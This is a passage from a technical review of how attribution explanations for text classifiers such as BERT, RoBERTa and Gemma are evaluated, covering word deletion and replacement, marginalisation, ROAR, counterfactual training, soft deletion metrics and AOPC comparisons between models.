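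### Word pieces and sentence length

Parts of a word can also depend on one another. If a tokeniser splits "unfunny" into "un" and "funny", deleting "un" has the same effect as deleting "not" from "not funny". Adding up the scores of the pieces and deleting whole words avoids this. Kong and colleagues rank word pieces, so their curves may include such cases.

They also found that hiding a word's vector after BERT has processed the sentence leaves traces of the word in other vectors, because BERT mixes information between positions. When they hid 40 per cent of the positions in each affected stream this way, their model scored 0.639 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes. When they deleted the text before BERT processed it, the score fell to 0.607.

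Text length affects how much redundancy remains after words are deleted. According to *UNMASK*, SST-2 sentences average 19 tokens and reviews from IMDB, a film website, average 231. Deleting three tokens removes 16 per cent of the average SST-2 sentence but only about 1 per cent of the average IMDB review, which probably repeats its verdict several times. Deleting 10 per cent of each text makes the shares equal, but it removes two tokens from the sentence and 23 from the review, so the remaining words in the review have far more chances to change roles.

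## Does the choice of replacement change which explanation wins?

The choice of replacement can change which explanation wins, most clearly when the explanations being compared also work by removing words. In one experiment, the same explanation method came last when the test deleted words and first when the test replaced them with other words. This is partly because some replacements disturb a classifier more than others, which researchers can measure without using any explanation.

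### Five replacements for the same missing words

Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, with different random seeds, on SST-2 and on SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. They compared five ways of removing the same tokens: an attention mask, the mask token, slicing the tokens out, the zero vector, and marginalisation, which fills the gaps with words that a language model proposes.

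The attention mask and the mask token did the least damage. The table shows the largest lead, in percentage points of accuracy, that the better of these two had over the third-best replacement:

| Model | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.42 | 1.61 |
| RoBERTa | 4.72 | 5.48 |

Other gaps were wider. For BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with the zero vector than with the mask token, even though the same words were removed. Marginalisation was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best replacement.

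Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how strange the altered texts are to the model. The same words are removed each time, so any difference in accuracy must come from the replacement. But a replacement can affect accuracy for reasons other than strangeness. With the mask token, BERT's predictions of the missing words may keep accuracy high. A replacement can also lower accuracy while producing ordinary text. If the reviewer wrote "The film is dreadful" and a language model fills the gap left by "dreadful" with "great", the new sentence is ordinary, but the classifier gets the label wrong.

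Marginalisation probably did poorly largely because the language model had little context for its proposals with 80 per cent of the tokens gone. Hase and colleagues averaged over only ten sampled fillings per text, but they had tried up to 100 and found that ten worked slightly better.

Still, the strangeness of texts with tokens removed seems to explain a good part of the gaps between the other four replacements. When Hase and colleagues also trained BERT on SNLI texts with tokens removed, these gaps almost disappeared, though the zero vector remained 2.23 points worse than the attention mask when 80 per cent of the tokens were removed.

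### How input marginalisation scores a word

Kim and colleagues developed input marginalisation to avoid comparing a sentence with one artificial blank. Their method compares the original word with the words that could plausibly have stood in its place:

1. Run the classifier on the full sentence and record its probability for the target class.
2. Hide one word with the mask token and have a separate BERT model estimate how likely each token in its vocabulary is at that position.
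3. Drop every candidate with a likelihood of 0.00001 or less, because trying all of the more than 30,000 tokens would take too long.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and run the classifier again.
5. Average these predictions, weighted by the candidates' likelihoods.
6. Subtract the log odds of the average from the log odds of the original prediction.

The classifier never receives the mask token, because only the separate BERT model uses it. With $q(v)$ for the likelihood of candidate $v$ and $x_{-i}$ for the sentence without word $i$, the calculation is

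$$\bar p_i=\frac{\sum_v q(v)\,p_c(x_{-i},v)}{\sum_v q(v)}$$

$$\text{score}_i=\log_2\frac{p_c(x)}{1-p_c(x)}-\log_2\frac{\bar p_i}{1-\bar p_i}$$

In the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with "not" would lower the positive probability from 0.979 to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 there, so this candidate lowers the average by about 0.001.

Kim and colleagues also changed the deletion test, because an ordinary one would have brought back the artificial blanks. Their test replaces the top-ranked tokens with words drawn from BERT's proposals and measures the area under the confidence curve. A smaller area is better because it means confidence fell faster. They stopped after replacing 20 per cent of the tokens because BERT's proposals get worse as more of the sentence disappears.

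Input marginalisation, Kim and colleagues' method, averaged 0.4972 over 700 SST-2 sentences. Leave-one-out averaged 0.5170 with the unknown token and 0.5284 with the padding token, which they call zero. They concluded that their method captures word importance more accurately. However, both their method and their test replace words with ones BERT proposes.

### The same explanations under two tests

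Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, repeated the comparison with two additions. They included plain leave-one-out, which cuts the word out and puts nothing in its place, and they ran a second test that deletes words in the same way. These are their results for a BERT classifier on SST-2, where lower is again better:

| Explanation method | Test deletes words | Test substitutes BERT's words |
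|---|---|---|
| Input marginalisation | 0.4732 | **0.4922** |
| Leave-one-out, padding token | 0.4374 | 0.4970 |
| Leave-one-out, unknown token | 0.4464 | 0.5047 |
| Plain leave-one-out | **0.4241** | 0.5065 |

Input marginalisation ranks worst in the first column and best in the second, while plain leave-one-out goes from best to worst. Both columns use the same classifier and explanations.

The winner also differed between the two tests on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people have highlighted the important words. Plain leave-one-out won the deletion test, 0.2506 to 0.3912, and marginalisation won the substitution test, 0.2816 to 0.3328. The same happened on SST-2 when Pham and colleagues took the substitute words from RoBERTa instead of BERT. Plain leave-one-out did not come last under substitution in either case, so the change of winner is a more dependable result than the finding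 that leave-one-out comes last.

The gaps between methods on SST-2 are fairly small. Marginalisation won the substitution test, which replaces words much as marginalisation itself does, but all four methods scored within 0.015 of each other. Pham and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

### Why a test favours methods that remove words its way

Pham and colleagues attribute the reversal to the replacement that a method shares with the test. Two invented words show how this works:

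| Word | Fall when cut out | Fall when BERT's words replace it |
|---|---|---|
| gripping | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| warm | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Plain leave-one-out ranks "gripping" first, and marginalisation ranks "warm" first. Each method scores higher on the test that repeats its own measurement. At the first step, leave-one-out scores 0.30 and marginalisation 0.20 on a deletion test, while marginalisation scores 0.25 and leave-one-out 0.10 on a substitution test.

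Neither win shows which word the classifier relied on more. Deleting "gripping" may damage the sentence in a way unrelated to sentiment. Or BERT may often replace it with "thrilling", which would hide how much "gripping" mattered. As with leave-one-out in the 2019 sentiment test, a side effect that raises a word's score also makes the fall larger in any test that uses the same replacement.

According to Pham and colleagues, comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle, though they did not measure it in either. Methods that don't remove words benefit less from matching the test, but those that approximate a removal, such as gradient times input, can still benefit somewhat.

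In a later experiment by Hase and colleagues, some methods could use the test's own scores to choose words. One of them, random search, tried many random sets of words and kept the set with the best score. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, although LIME used the same attention mask as the test and every method had about the same number of network runs. On SNLI, random search scored −1.54 points and LIME scored 20.00, where lower is better. Results on comprehensiveness were mixed.

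Random search's good sufficiency scores make sense if the goal is to find a few words that keep the model confident. Hase and colleagues treat this as a search problem, so the best search method should score highest. But random search doesn't require understanding how the network reached its answer, so its good scores are a reason not to treat sufficiency as a direct measure of faithfulness.

### Is marginalisation worse, or only badly matched?

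Since each deletion test favoured one method, Pham and colleagues also used ROAR, which removes the top-ranked words from the training data too and retrains the classifier. If a method finds the important words, the retrained classifier should do badly. Accuracy on SST-2 was 92.62 per cent with all words present. With 10 per cent of the words deleted, it fell to 74.59 per cent using the rankings from plain leave-one-out and 76.22 per cent using those from marginalisation, compared with 89.22 per cent for words deleted at random.

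The difference between the two methods was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the other five comparisons found no significant difference. Two of those deleted 20 or 30 per cent of the words, and three let BERT replace the words, one at each of the three levels. At 30 per cent deletion, marginalisation was slightly ahead. If the two methods were equally good, six independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. The significant result also came from the version of ROAR that deletes words, as plain leave-one-out does.

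These figures suggest that both methods find words that matter and that neither is clearly better. Pham and colleagues' main claim is that they found no evidence that marginalisation improves on plain leave-one-out.

They also compared the explanations with words that people had highlighted. On the Stanford treebank, the overlap (words marked by both divided by words marked by either) was 0.2756 for plain leave-one-out and 0.2377 for marginalisation. This is mainly evidence about plausibility. They also gave the classifier's last layer random weights, which is a more relevant test of faithfulness. On SST-2, this changed the sign of 71.41 per cent of the leave-one-out scores but only 62.27 per cent of the marginalisation scores. A score that depends on the classifier should change when the classifier does, so marginalisation may partly reflect BERT's expectations about language.

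### The "stepping stone" problem

Pham and colleagues trace this to words that BERT can easily predict. One review calls a film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". BERT gave the original word a likelihood of 0.9793 when they hid "stepping" and 0.9760 when they hid "stone". In both cases, marginalisation therefore compares the sentence almost entirely with itself.

If $\pi$ is the original word's likelihood and $r$ the average prediction over all other candidates, the fall in probability is

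$$p_c(x)-\bar p_i=(1-\pi)\,(p_c(x)-r)$$

For "stepping", the fall can't exceed 0.0207, even if replacing it with any other word would completely reverse the prediction. This limit depends only on BERT, so it is the same for every classifier. On the treebank, BERT's first guess was the original word about 49 per cent of the time, and BERT gave it an average likelihood of about 0.82 in those cases. Pham and colleagues put the typical limit for such words at roughly 0.19 and conclude that highly predictable words always score near zero.

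"Always" is too strong, because Kim and colleagues' final score uses log odds. Suppose a classifier is 0.999 confident, the original word has a likelihood of 0.98, and every other candidate would lower the confidence to zero. The average confidence falls only to about 0.979, but the score is about 4.4. The objection holds when the substitutes barely change the prediction or the classifier is less confident. It holds for "stepping", which scored close to zero and stayed there when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier three times.

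A classifier that responds strongly to "stepping" uses the word, even if BERT can predict it from the rest of the sentence. One could defend the low score as a measure of how little information the word adds to that context. "Stepping" and "stone" also lower each other's scores, since each helps BERT predict the other.

Leaving the original word out of the average would not solve the problem, because the remaining words would be ones that BERT considers very unlikely. Its next guess for "stepping", for example, was "rolling", with a likelihood of only 0.0050. Pham and colleagues suggest that marginalisation might work better on whole phrases. Kim and colleagues' method can already score several words together, though the number of combinations grows quickly.

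### One missing word or many

Natural substitutes may matter less when only one word is missing. Pham and colleagues' classifier was 87.83 per cent accurate on the treebank. Its accuracy fell by an average of 3.52 points when a single token was deleted, and by 2.20 points when BERT replaced the token instead. It fell by 16.38 points on LIME's altered copies, which lack about half of their tokens.

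Pham and colleagues therefore doubt that leave-one-out needs realistic substitutes. The averages support their doubt, but averages can hide problems with particular words. For example, the padding token's effect on the comma would not have shown up in accuracy, because the label stayed the same.

Realistic substitutes did help LIME. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's altered copies, then ran ROAR on the new explanations. When 10 per cent of the words were deleted, accuracy was 73.99 per cent with BERT and 75.51 per cent without it. At 30 per cent, the gap was larger, 70.82 compared with 77.45. However, the new explanations did not agree better with human highlights.

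A deletion test is somewhere between these cases. Removing 20 per cent of a 20-token sentence takes out four tokens, so an explanation may be based on single deletions that do little harm but be tested on a sentence with several gaps.

### Why did zeroing and cutting agree in 2019?

Arras and colleagues compared explanations of their bi-LSTM and found similar results whether they zeroed words or cut them out. This is a small check for the bias that Pham and colleagues later described. The main test cut words out, but the leave-one-out scores came from zeroing embeddings, so switching the test to zeroing made it match leave-one-out exactly. The switch apparently changed little, but without figures for zeroing, we can't rule out that it gave leave-one-out a modest advantage.

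Several things may explain the difference from the later reversal. Zeroing and cutting both leave a gap, whereas marginalisation brings in new words. In Pham and colleagues' deletion test on SST-2, the three versions of leave-one-out scored fairly close together, with marginalisation further away. Many of the 2019 methods were much further apart to begin with, so a side effect would have to be very large to reverse their order.

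Arras and colleagues also measured accuracy, while Pham and colleagues measured confidence, which responds to much smaller effects. Zeroing a word affects an LSTM differently from BERT. None of these experiments varied one factor at a time, so we can't tell which one mattered most.

The 10.45-point loss that Hase and colleagues measured for the zero vector doesn't contradict the 2019 finding either. If the zero vector does the same extra harm whichever word it replaces, it lowers all the deletion curves without changing their order.

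### What happens in larger language models?

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared seven replacement methods on Google's Gemma-2b, a small decoder-only language model. They tested a version fine-tuned for each classification task and a general instruction-tuned version. One method deleted the top-ranked words, two replaced them with either the unknown token or the mask token, and one hid them with an attention mask. The other three used language models trained as editors to rewrite those words and push the prediction towards another class.

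For each text, they replaced the top-ranked 10 per cent of the tokens, then another 10 per cent at a time, until the label changed or they had replaced half of the text. They ranked explanation methods by how few tokens it took to change the label. On the task-trained model, all seven replacements gave similar rankings. On the instruction-following model, the rankings agreed well only among the three editors.

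Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh think strange inputs are the likely cause. They counted an altered SST-2 sentence as strange if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99 per cent of a sample of original sentences. The table gives the percentage of strange sentences for the instruction-following model when each of three explanation methods chose the words. KernelSHAP works much like LIME.

| Replacement | Words chosen by gradient | Words chosen by leave-one-out | Words chosen by KernelSHAP |
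|---|---|---|---|
| Three editors | 1.4–8.3 | 1.3–10.9 | 1.7–6.4 |
| Slicing out | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Attention mask | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Unknown token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |

Hase and colleagues recommended the attention mask and the mask token as replacements for ordinary BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. On this model, both produced mostly strange inputs, so the recommendation may not carry over to decoder-only models. When words were sliced out, the strangeness of the remaining text also depended heavily on which explanation chose the words. A random baseline can't correct for side effects that differ between explanation methods.

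For the task-trained model, at most 2.3 per cent of sentences counted as strange under any replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point out that further training on a task makes a model less sensitive to changes in style. The low figures may therefore reflect this reduced sensitivity rather than normal text. The model's rankings also agreed across replacements, so the reduced sensitivity may have been enough to stabilise the test.

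The agreement among the three editors is weaker evidence than it looks. They all learned to rewrite text in the same way, so one would expect their results to agree more than those from using a mask token and slicing out. An editor may also add evidence when it removes a word, for example by replacing "good" with "bad". The test then measures how easily a rewrite can flip the label rather than how the prediction changes without "good".

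Much of the more recent work uses only one replacement, which varies from paper to paper. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to the removed tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, replaces words in the question with the padding token. *DMDIntel* uses whitespace and reports that its method ranks first or second for every model and dataset. None of these choices is obviously wrong, but a method that wins under one may not win under another.

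*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* says that results depend on how a tester removes tokens, and recommends comparing methods under identical changes. This prevents one kind of unfairness, but Kim and colleagues had already tested every method with replacement words from BERT, and the test still favoured the method that itself used BERT's words. A tester would also need to repeat the comparison with a replacement that none of the methods uses.

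Changing the replacement doesn't reliably remove the side effects either. Sridhar and colleagues tried this on images, text and tables, and for text they deleted words instead of inserting a placeholder. These changes did not consistently reduce the shift towards particular classes across their datasets. They measured the models' predictions, but not whether the ranking of explanation methods changed.

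*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) is evidence that a ranking of methods can stay the same when the test changes. Its method, HETA, came first on several deletion-based measures, and the paper reports the same order of methods under ROAR but does not print the ROAR figures. A method with a large enough lead could well stay ahead under different replacements. But HETA's score includes how far the output shifts when it masks a token, so it may lead partly because it resembles the tests.

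## Can retraining or softer deletion repair the test?

Retraining and softer deletion each repair part of the word-deletion test but have their own problems. Retraining on text with gaps makes the gaps familiar to the classifier, but the tested classifier may then not be the one that produced the explanation. Softer deletion keeps the original classifier and removes words only partially, but the network still receives embeddings that don't match any word.

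### Removing words before training

ROAR, which Pham and colleagues used to compare leave-one-out with marginalisation, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and compute relevance scores for every text in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked words in all these texts, for example the top 10 per cent.
3. Train a new classifier from fresh starting weights on the altered training texts.
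4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test texts.
5. Repeat with other percentages, and with a random ranking as the baseline.

Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. If accuracy after retraining falls further than it does with random removal, the top-ranked features were probably informative. If it doesn't, either those features were unimportant or other features carry the same information.

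Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and tried to separate these two cases. In their example, a reviewer calls a movie great and says they really liked it. When "great" is masked, a retrained classifier can still learn from "liked", even if the original relied entirely on "great".

Their recursive ROAR therefore masks 10 per cent of the words at a time, and after each round it retrains the classifier and uses the new one to rank the words that remain. Once "great" is gone, the new classifier has to use "liked", so a faithful method should now rank "liked" highly.

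To summarise a whole curve, they compare it with the curve for random masking:

$$100\times\frac{\text{area between the random curve and the method's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and performance with every word masked}}$$

A method no better than random scores 0, and one that destroyed all performance in the first round would score 100. These are the results for the two sentiment datasets, on a bi-LSTM with attention and on RoBERTa:

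| Explanation method | SST, bi-LSTM | SST, RoBERTa | IMDB, bi-LSTM | IMDB, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 15.7 | – | 29.8 | – |
| Gradient | 7.6 | 26.1 | 3.1 | 25.4 |
| Gradient times input | 28.0 | 18.6 | 28.4 | 16.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 37.8 | 32.9 | 32.5 | 35.1 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradients at 50 points between an all-zero input and the real one, then multiplies by the input. It has the highest score in every column. Gradient and gradient times input swap ranks between the two networks, so a result for one architecture may not carry over to the other. Integrated gradients also does not keep its lead on other tasks. On one set of artificial reading-comprehension questions, it scored −27.9 with RoBERTa, which is worse than random.

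The number of tokens masked in each round also matters. IMDB reviews averaged 181 tokens in the bi-LSTM experiments, so a 10 per cent round masks about 18 tokens from a single ranking, and those tokens may well carry much the same information. Madsen and colleagues also masked one token per round, for up to ten rounds. On a task with long health records, masking ten tokens chosen this way by integrated gradients reduced RoBERTa's performance to 55 per cent, while masking about 51 tokens in a single round reduced it only to 65 per cent.

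On IMDB, using smaller rounds moved integrated gradients from the highest score for the bi-LSTM to clearly the worst of the methods. Madsen and colleagues say their general conclusion still holds: the best method depends on the task and the model. That is true, but someone choosing a method for film reviews would draw opposite conclusions about integrated gradients from the two versions. The one-token version covers only the first ten tokens, which is closer to what a reader looks at in a heatmap.

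### What a retrained classifier can't show

For the classifier that relies on a director's name and ignores "wonderful", an explanation that highlights the name is faithful. Under ROAR, the tester removes the name from every review and trains a new classifier, which learns from "wonderful" instead. Accuracy hardly changes, so the faithful explanation appears no better than a random one.

Recursive ROAR would remove "wonderful" in the next round, and accuracy would then fall. But the ranking that selects "wonderful" explains the second classifier. Only the first round uses explanations of the original model, so the rest of the curve shows how well the method explains the retrained models. Madsen and colleagues accept that they evaluate an architecture rather than one trained model. Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge that the model has changed, though they consider a fall in accuracy good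 evidence that the original model used the removed features.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show why that inference can fail. Their argument concerns any processing step that receives only the relevance scores and has no access to the input or the model. Such a step can't add information about the model:

$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

Here $A$ is the original scores, $\tilde A$ the processed scores, $X$ the input, and $Z$ the model together with the explanation method. $I$ is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If ROAR measured information about the model, this kind of processing shouldn't improve a method's result.

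The counterexample has two features, each set by a coin toss, and the label equals the first. An explanation points to the first feature or the second, depending on the model. Removing the feature it points to leaves the label recoverable half the time. A rule that always points to the first feature contains no information about the model, but it gets a better ROAR score than the explanation because it always removes the feature that determines the label.

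A fixed list of sentiment words could also score well on ROAR in film reviews, even if the original model didn't use those words. Removing words such as "superb" and "dull" from all the training texts would probably hurt any new classifier. A ranking scores well on ROAR if it finds words that predict the label in the data, but a faithful ranking puts those words at the top only to the extent that the original model relied on them.

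Song and colleagues also tested real explanations on three image datasets. When they smoothed the relevance maps with two simple filters, the ROAR score improved in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 of 81 with the other, though some of the differences were small. They trace the effect to the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, retrained accuracy was 70.99 per cent after removing half the pixels at random, but 28.15 per cent after removing one random rectangle of the same size. They did not test text, but removing a whole phrase may likewise score better than removing the same number of scattered words.

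The choice of words to delete can also reveal a review's label to the retrained classifier. Madsen and colleagues compute relevance for the true class, so the label influences which words disappear. Suppose "and" appears in 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones. A classifier using only this word would be right 60 per cent of the time. If the test deletes "and" only from positive reviews, every remaining "and" marks a negative review. The retrained classifier can label those 40 negative and everything else positive, so deleting the word raises its accuracy to 70 per cent. The positions of the gaps could also leak the label if a method tends to pick adjectives in positive reviews and negations in negative ones.

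Switching to the predicted class would change little, because an accurate classifier's predictions mostly match the labels. Madsen and colleagues saw signs of leakage mainly in artificial tasks. They argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more. But a poor score may then come from leakage, which weakens their claim that recursive ROAR can show a method to be unfaithful. Leakage could also make a method win a comparison because it picks much the same words whatever the class.

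Both versions of ROAR return one curve for a whole dataset, so neither shows whether the heatmap for a particular review is right. They also take a lot of computation, because every method and every percentage needs its own training runs. Madsen and colleagues consider ROAR difficult to apply to large language models for this reason.

### Training a classifier to expect gaps

Hase and colleagues retrain only once, before anyone computes an explanation. In their method, counterfactual training, each text in a batch appears twice, once in full and once with only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its tokens. The shortened copy keeps the original label. The resulting classifier is used for the actual task, the explanations and the deletion test, so a tester can check a single explanation of the model in use.

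The cost in accuracy is small, averaging 0.7 points over six datasets. When Hase and colleagues removed tokens at random, the new classifiers were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones. Comprehensiveness fell, however. The table shows it for random search:

| Dataset and task | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, trained with gaps | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, trained with gaps |
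|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 56.11 | 48.98 | 92.89 | 92.43 |
| SNLI, sentence pairs | 87.36 | 84.63 | 85.84 | 85.08 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 55.78 | 31.62 | 74.16 | 73.76 |
| FEVER, fact-checking | 32.47 | 18.84 | 89.66 | 89.72 |
| MultiRC, reading comprehension | 35.29 | 22.19 | 68.96 | 67.76 |
| Evidence Inference, medical trials | 42.81 | 26.48 | 58.81 | 57.35 |

The largest fall in comprehensiveness is 24.16 points, on BoolQ. The two kinds of classifier had almost the same accuracy and went through the same search, but one scored 43 per cent lower than the other. A comprehensiveness of 56 from an ordinary classifier therefore can't be taken as the amount of evidence in the removed words, since part of it may depend on how the classifier handles inputs unlike those in its training data.

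The rankings of methods changed less than their scores, at least for sentiment. On SST-2, all seven methods kept the same order on comprehensiveness. On SNLI, five pairs of methods switched order on sufficiency, where lower is better. Anchors, which searches for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction, scored better than LIME on ordinary classifiers (11.93 to LIME's 20.00) but worse on those trained with gaps (30.96 to LIME's 27.08).

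The training inputs only approximately match the test inputs. The shortened training copies keep at most 50 per cent of the tokens, whereas a comprehensiveness test keeps 50 to 95 per cent, so the copies are closer to the inputs of a sufficiency test. The copies also have words removed at random, whereas the test removes words based on an explanation. Hase and colleagues say that using real explanations to remove words during training could require up to 1,000 times as many runs through the network. When they tried this on a small scale, the scores sometimes stayed close to those of ordinary models.

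Keeping the original label creates another problem. If "not" is deleted from a negative review that says "not good", the classifier has to learn that the remaining text is negative. Hase and colleagues answer that a good model will treat a mask token as a sign of missing evidence and adjust its confidence. That should reduce the negation problem, since "good" after a mask might once have been "not good". Their answer works less well for slicing words out, which they also recommend with this training, because the sliced text has no visible gap. The classifier then learns from text that looks like ordinary praise but has a negative label.

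Hase and colleagues don't claim to remove the influence of the random seed completely. Anyone who has to explain a classifier already in use would need to replace it first, and would then be explaining a different model. According to Hase and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues independently developed an equivalent form of training that hides words with an attention mask.

EVAL-X, a method by Jethani and colleagues, keeps the original classifier and trains a separate model on texts with missing words, solely to score explanations. Hase and colleagues object that its scores may not reflect what the original classifier does. If the classifier relies on the director's name but the separate model has learned to rely on "wonderful", an explanation that correctly ranks the name first will score poorly.

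### Removing words by degrees

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, leave the training alone and change the deletion. Ordinary comprehensiveness treats every word in the rationale alike, even if the explanation gave one of them ten times the relevance of another. Zhao and Aletras instead remove part of each word's embedding, in proportion to its score. For a word with relevance $a_i$ between 0 and 1, they keep each number in the embedding with probability

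$$q_i=\begin{cases}a_i & \text{for soft sufficiency}\\ 1-a_i & \text{for soft comprehensiveness}\end{cases}$$

and set the rest to zero. If an embedding has 60 numbers and the word's relevance is 0.8, the soft comprehensiveness test keeps about 12 of them. A word with relevance 0.1 keeps about 54. They divide the resulting fall in confidence by the fall for a sequence of zero vectors, and they reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better on both measures.

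The test now uses the size of the scores as well as their order, and it needs no cut-off between the rationale and the rest of the text. But it still sets some of the numbers in the word embeddings to zero. The resulting embeddings belong to no word in the vocabulary, so they may still be unfamiliar to the model. Zhao and Aletras compare their procedure to dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen numbers to zero. Dropout normally scales up the remaining numbers to compensate, but their formula omits this step.

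The formula also needs relevance scores that work as probabilities, but LRP produces some negative scores, which a tester has to convert. Shifting all the scores up would give a strongly opposing word a score near zero, so the comprehensiveness test would leave it almost intact. Taking absolute values would make the test remove it along with the supporting words.

To find out whether the soft measures are better, Zhao and Aletras used diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a measure scores a real explanation above a random one for the same text. They averaged over five explanation methods and four tasks, including SST:

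| Measure | Ordinary version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The improvement is clear, but the scores are still low. A measure that couldn't distinguish real explanations from random ones would score about 0.5 if there were no ties. Soft comprehensiveness scores barely above that, and the other three measures score below it. Ties probably account for some of the shortfall, because the formulas record a zero whenever removing words raises the model's confidence. Diagnosticity also depends on the assumption that real explanations are usually more faithful than random ones, which is plausible but is part of what the tests are meant to check.

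### Keeping the same share of words

In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed a version of the soft test for language models. It keeps or zeroes each word's whole embedding, using the relevance score as the probability of keeping it, and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities shift. Huang and Chan found a flaw in this version. An explanation that gave every word a relevance of 0.9 would keep nearly the whole text and do very well on sufficiency, even though it did not distinguish between the words.

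Their results for Llama on IMDB reviews show the effect:

| Explanation method | Expected number of words kept | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Value zeroing scores a word by the effect of zeroing its internal representation. Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, apparently because the test kept so many words when it used them. High average relevance can also improve a method's result on comprehensiveness, because the test then removes more words.

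Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a fixed share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the relevance of word $i$ and $m$ is the number of words. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The averages are 0.50 and 0.80. Squaring the first set gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, and raising the second to the fifth power gives 0.59, 0.33 and 0.17. Both sets now average about 0.36, so each method keeps about 36 per cent of the text on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and use the area under the resulting curve.

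The correction makes the comparison fairer but loses some of the information soft deletion was meant to add. It keeps the order of the words but changes the relative sizes of their scores. In the example, the second method scored its top word about 1.3 times as high as its lowest, and the correction raises that ratio to about 3.5.

It also doesn't reliably rank random scores last. On SST-2 with Llama and Mistral, random scores ranked first of nine on the corrected comprehensiveness measure for one model and second for the other, though they ranked last on the corrected sufficiency measure for both. In the SST-2 curves for Llama, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the test kept roughly half to two thirds of the words. Huang and Chan suggest that the models may need more context, or that the explanations may put their top words in the wrong order. A third possibility is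 that a prompt of mostly zero vectors is too unlike normal text for the choice of remaining words to matter much.

Grad-ELLM had the best average corrected comprehensiveness for both models, but for one model that average depends heavily on a single dataset, BoolQ. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would drop to fourth for that model. Some BoolQ scores exceed 2, which means that removing part of the input shifted the output more than twice as far as the all-zero reference did.

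These results come from dynamic routing, where the model recomputes its attention after each removal. Huang and Chan say this shows which words *could* be useful to the model. Under fixed routing, which keeps the original attention shares, Grad-ELLM remained first on average comprehensiveness for one model but fell to seventh of nine for the other.

Holding attention fixed raised every method's comprehensiveness score on the short SST-2 sentences and lowered every score on the longer IMDB reviews, for both models. Readjusted attention may help a model compensate for missing words in a short sentence but add to the disturbance in a long review. However, the scores are measured relative to the output for an all-zero input, and holding attention fixed may change that output too. Fixing the share of words kept removes one unfair advantage, but the choice between holding attention fixed and letting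 it readjust can still change which method scores best. Huang and Chan note that the altered embeddings may still differ from natural text.

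## Can deletion scores be compared between models?

Researchers also use deletion scores to compare models. They train a classifier in a new way, explain it and the old one with the same method, and call the new one more interpretable if its AOPC is higher. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (*Normalized AOPC*, 2025) found eleven studies at leading venues that compare AOPC between models, and argue such comparisons can mislead. The highest and lowest scores a ranking can reach depend on the model, so a perfect explanation of one model can score lower than a flawed explanation of another.

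### Each model has its own range

Suppose two classifiers both assign a 0.90 probability of being positive to the review "funny, warm, clever" and a 0.50 probability to an empty text. In both models, each word contributes a fixed amount regardless of which other words are present.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from deleting "funny" | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Fall from deleting "warm" | 0.06 | 0.14 |
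| Fall from deleting "clever" | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Highest reachable AOPC | 0.353 | 0.287 |
| Lowest reachable AOPC | 0.180 | 0.247 |

An explanation of model A that wrongly ranks "clever" above "warm" has an AOPC of 0.347, while the correct explanation of model B can't score above 0.287. Model A's explanation scores higher only because model A relies mostly on one word, so the first deletion causes most of the drop in its prediction.

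Interactions between words also shift the range of reachable AOPC scores. Edin and colleagues built two small models with four features each. Both models add 0.7 for the first pair of features and 0.3 for the second. In the first model, either feature of a pair is enough, like "funny" and "clever" in the earlier example. In the second, both must be present, so removing either one cancels the pair's contribution. AOPC can range from 0.325 to 0.6 in the first model and from 0.65 to 0.925 in the second, so the worst ranking for the second model scores higher than the best ranking for the first.

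### Rescaling the score

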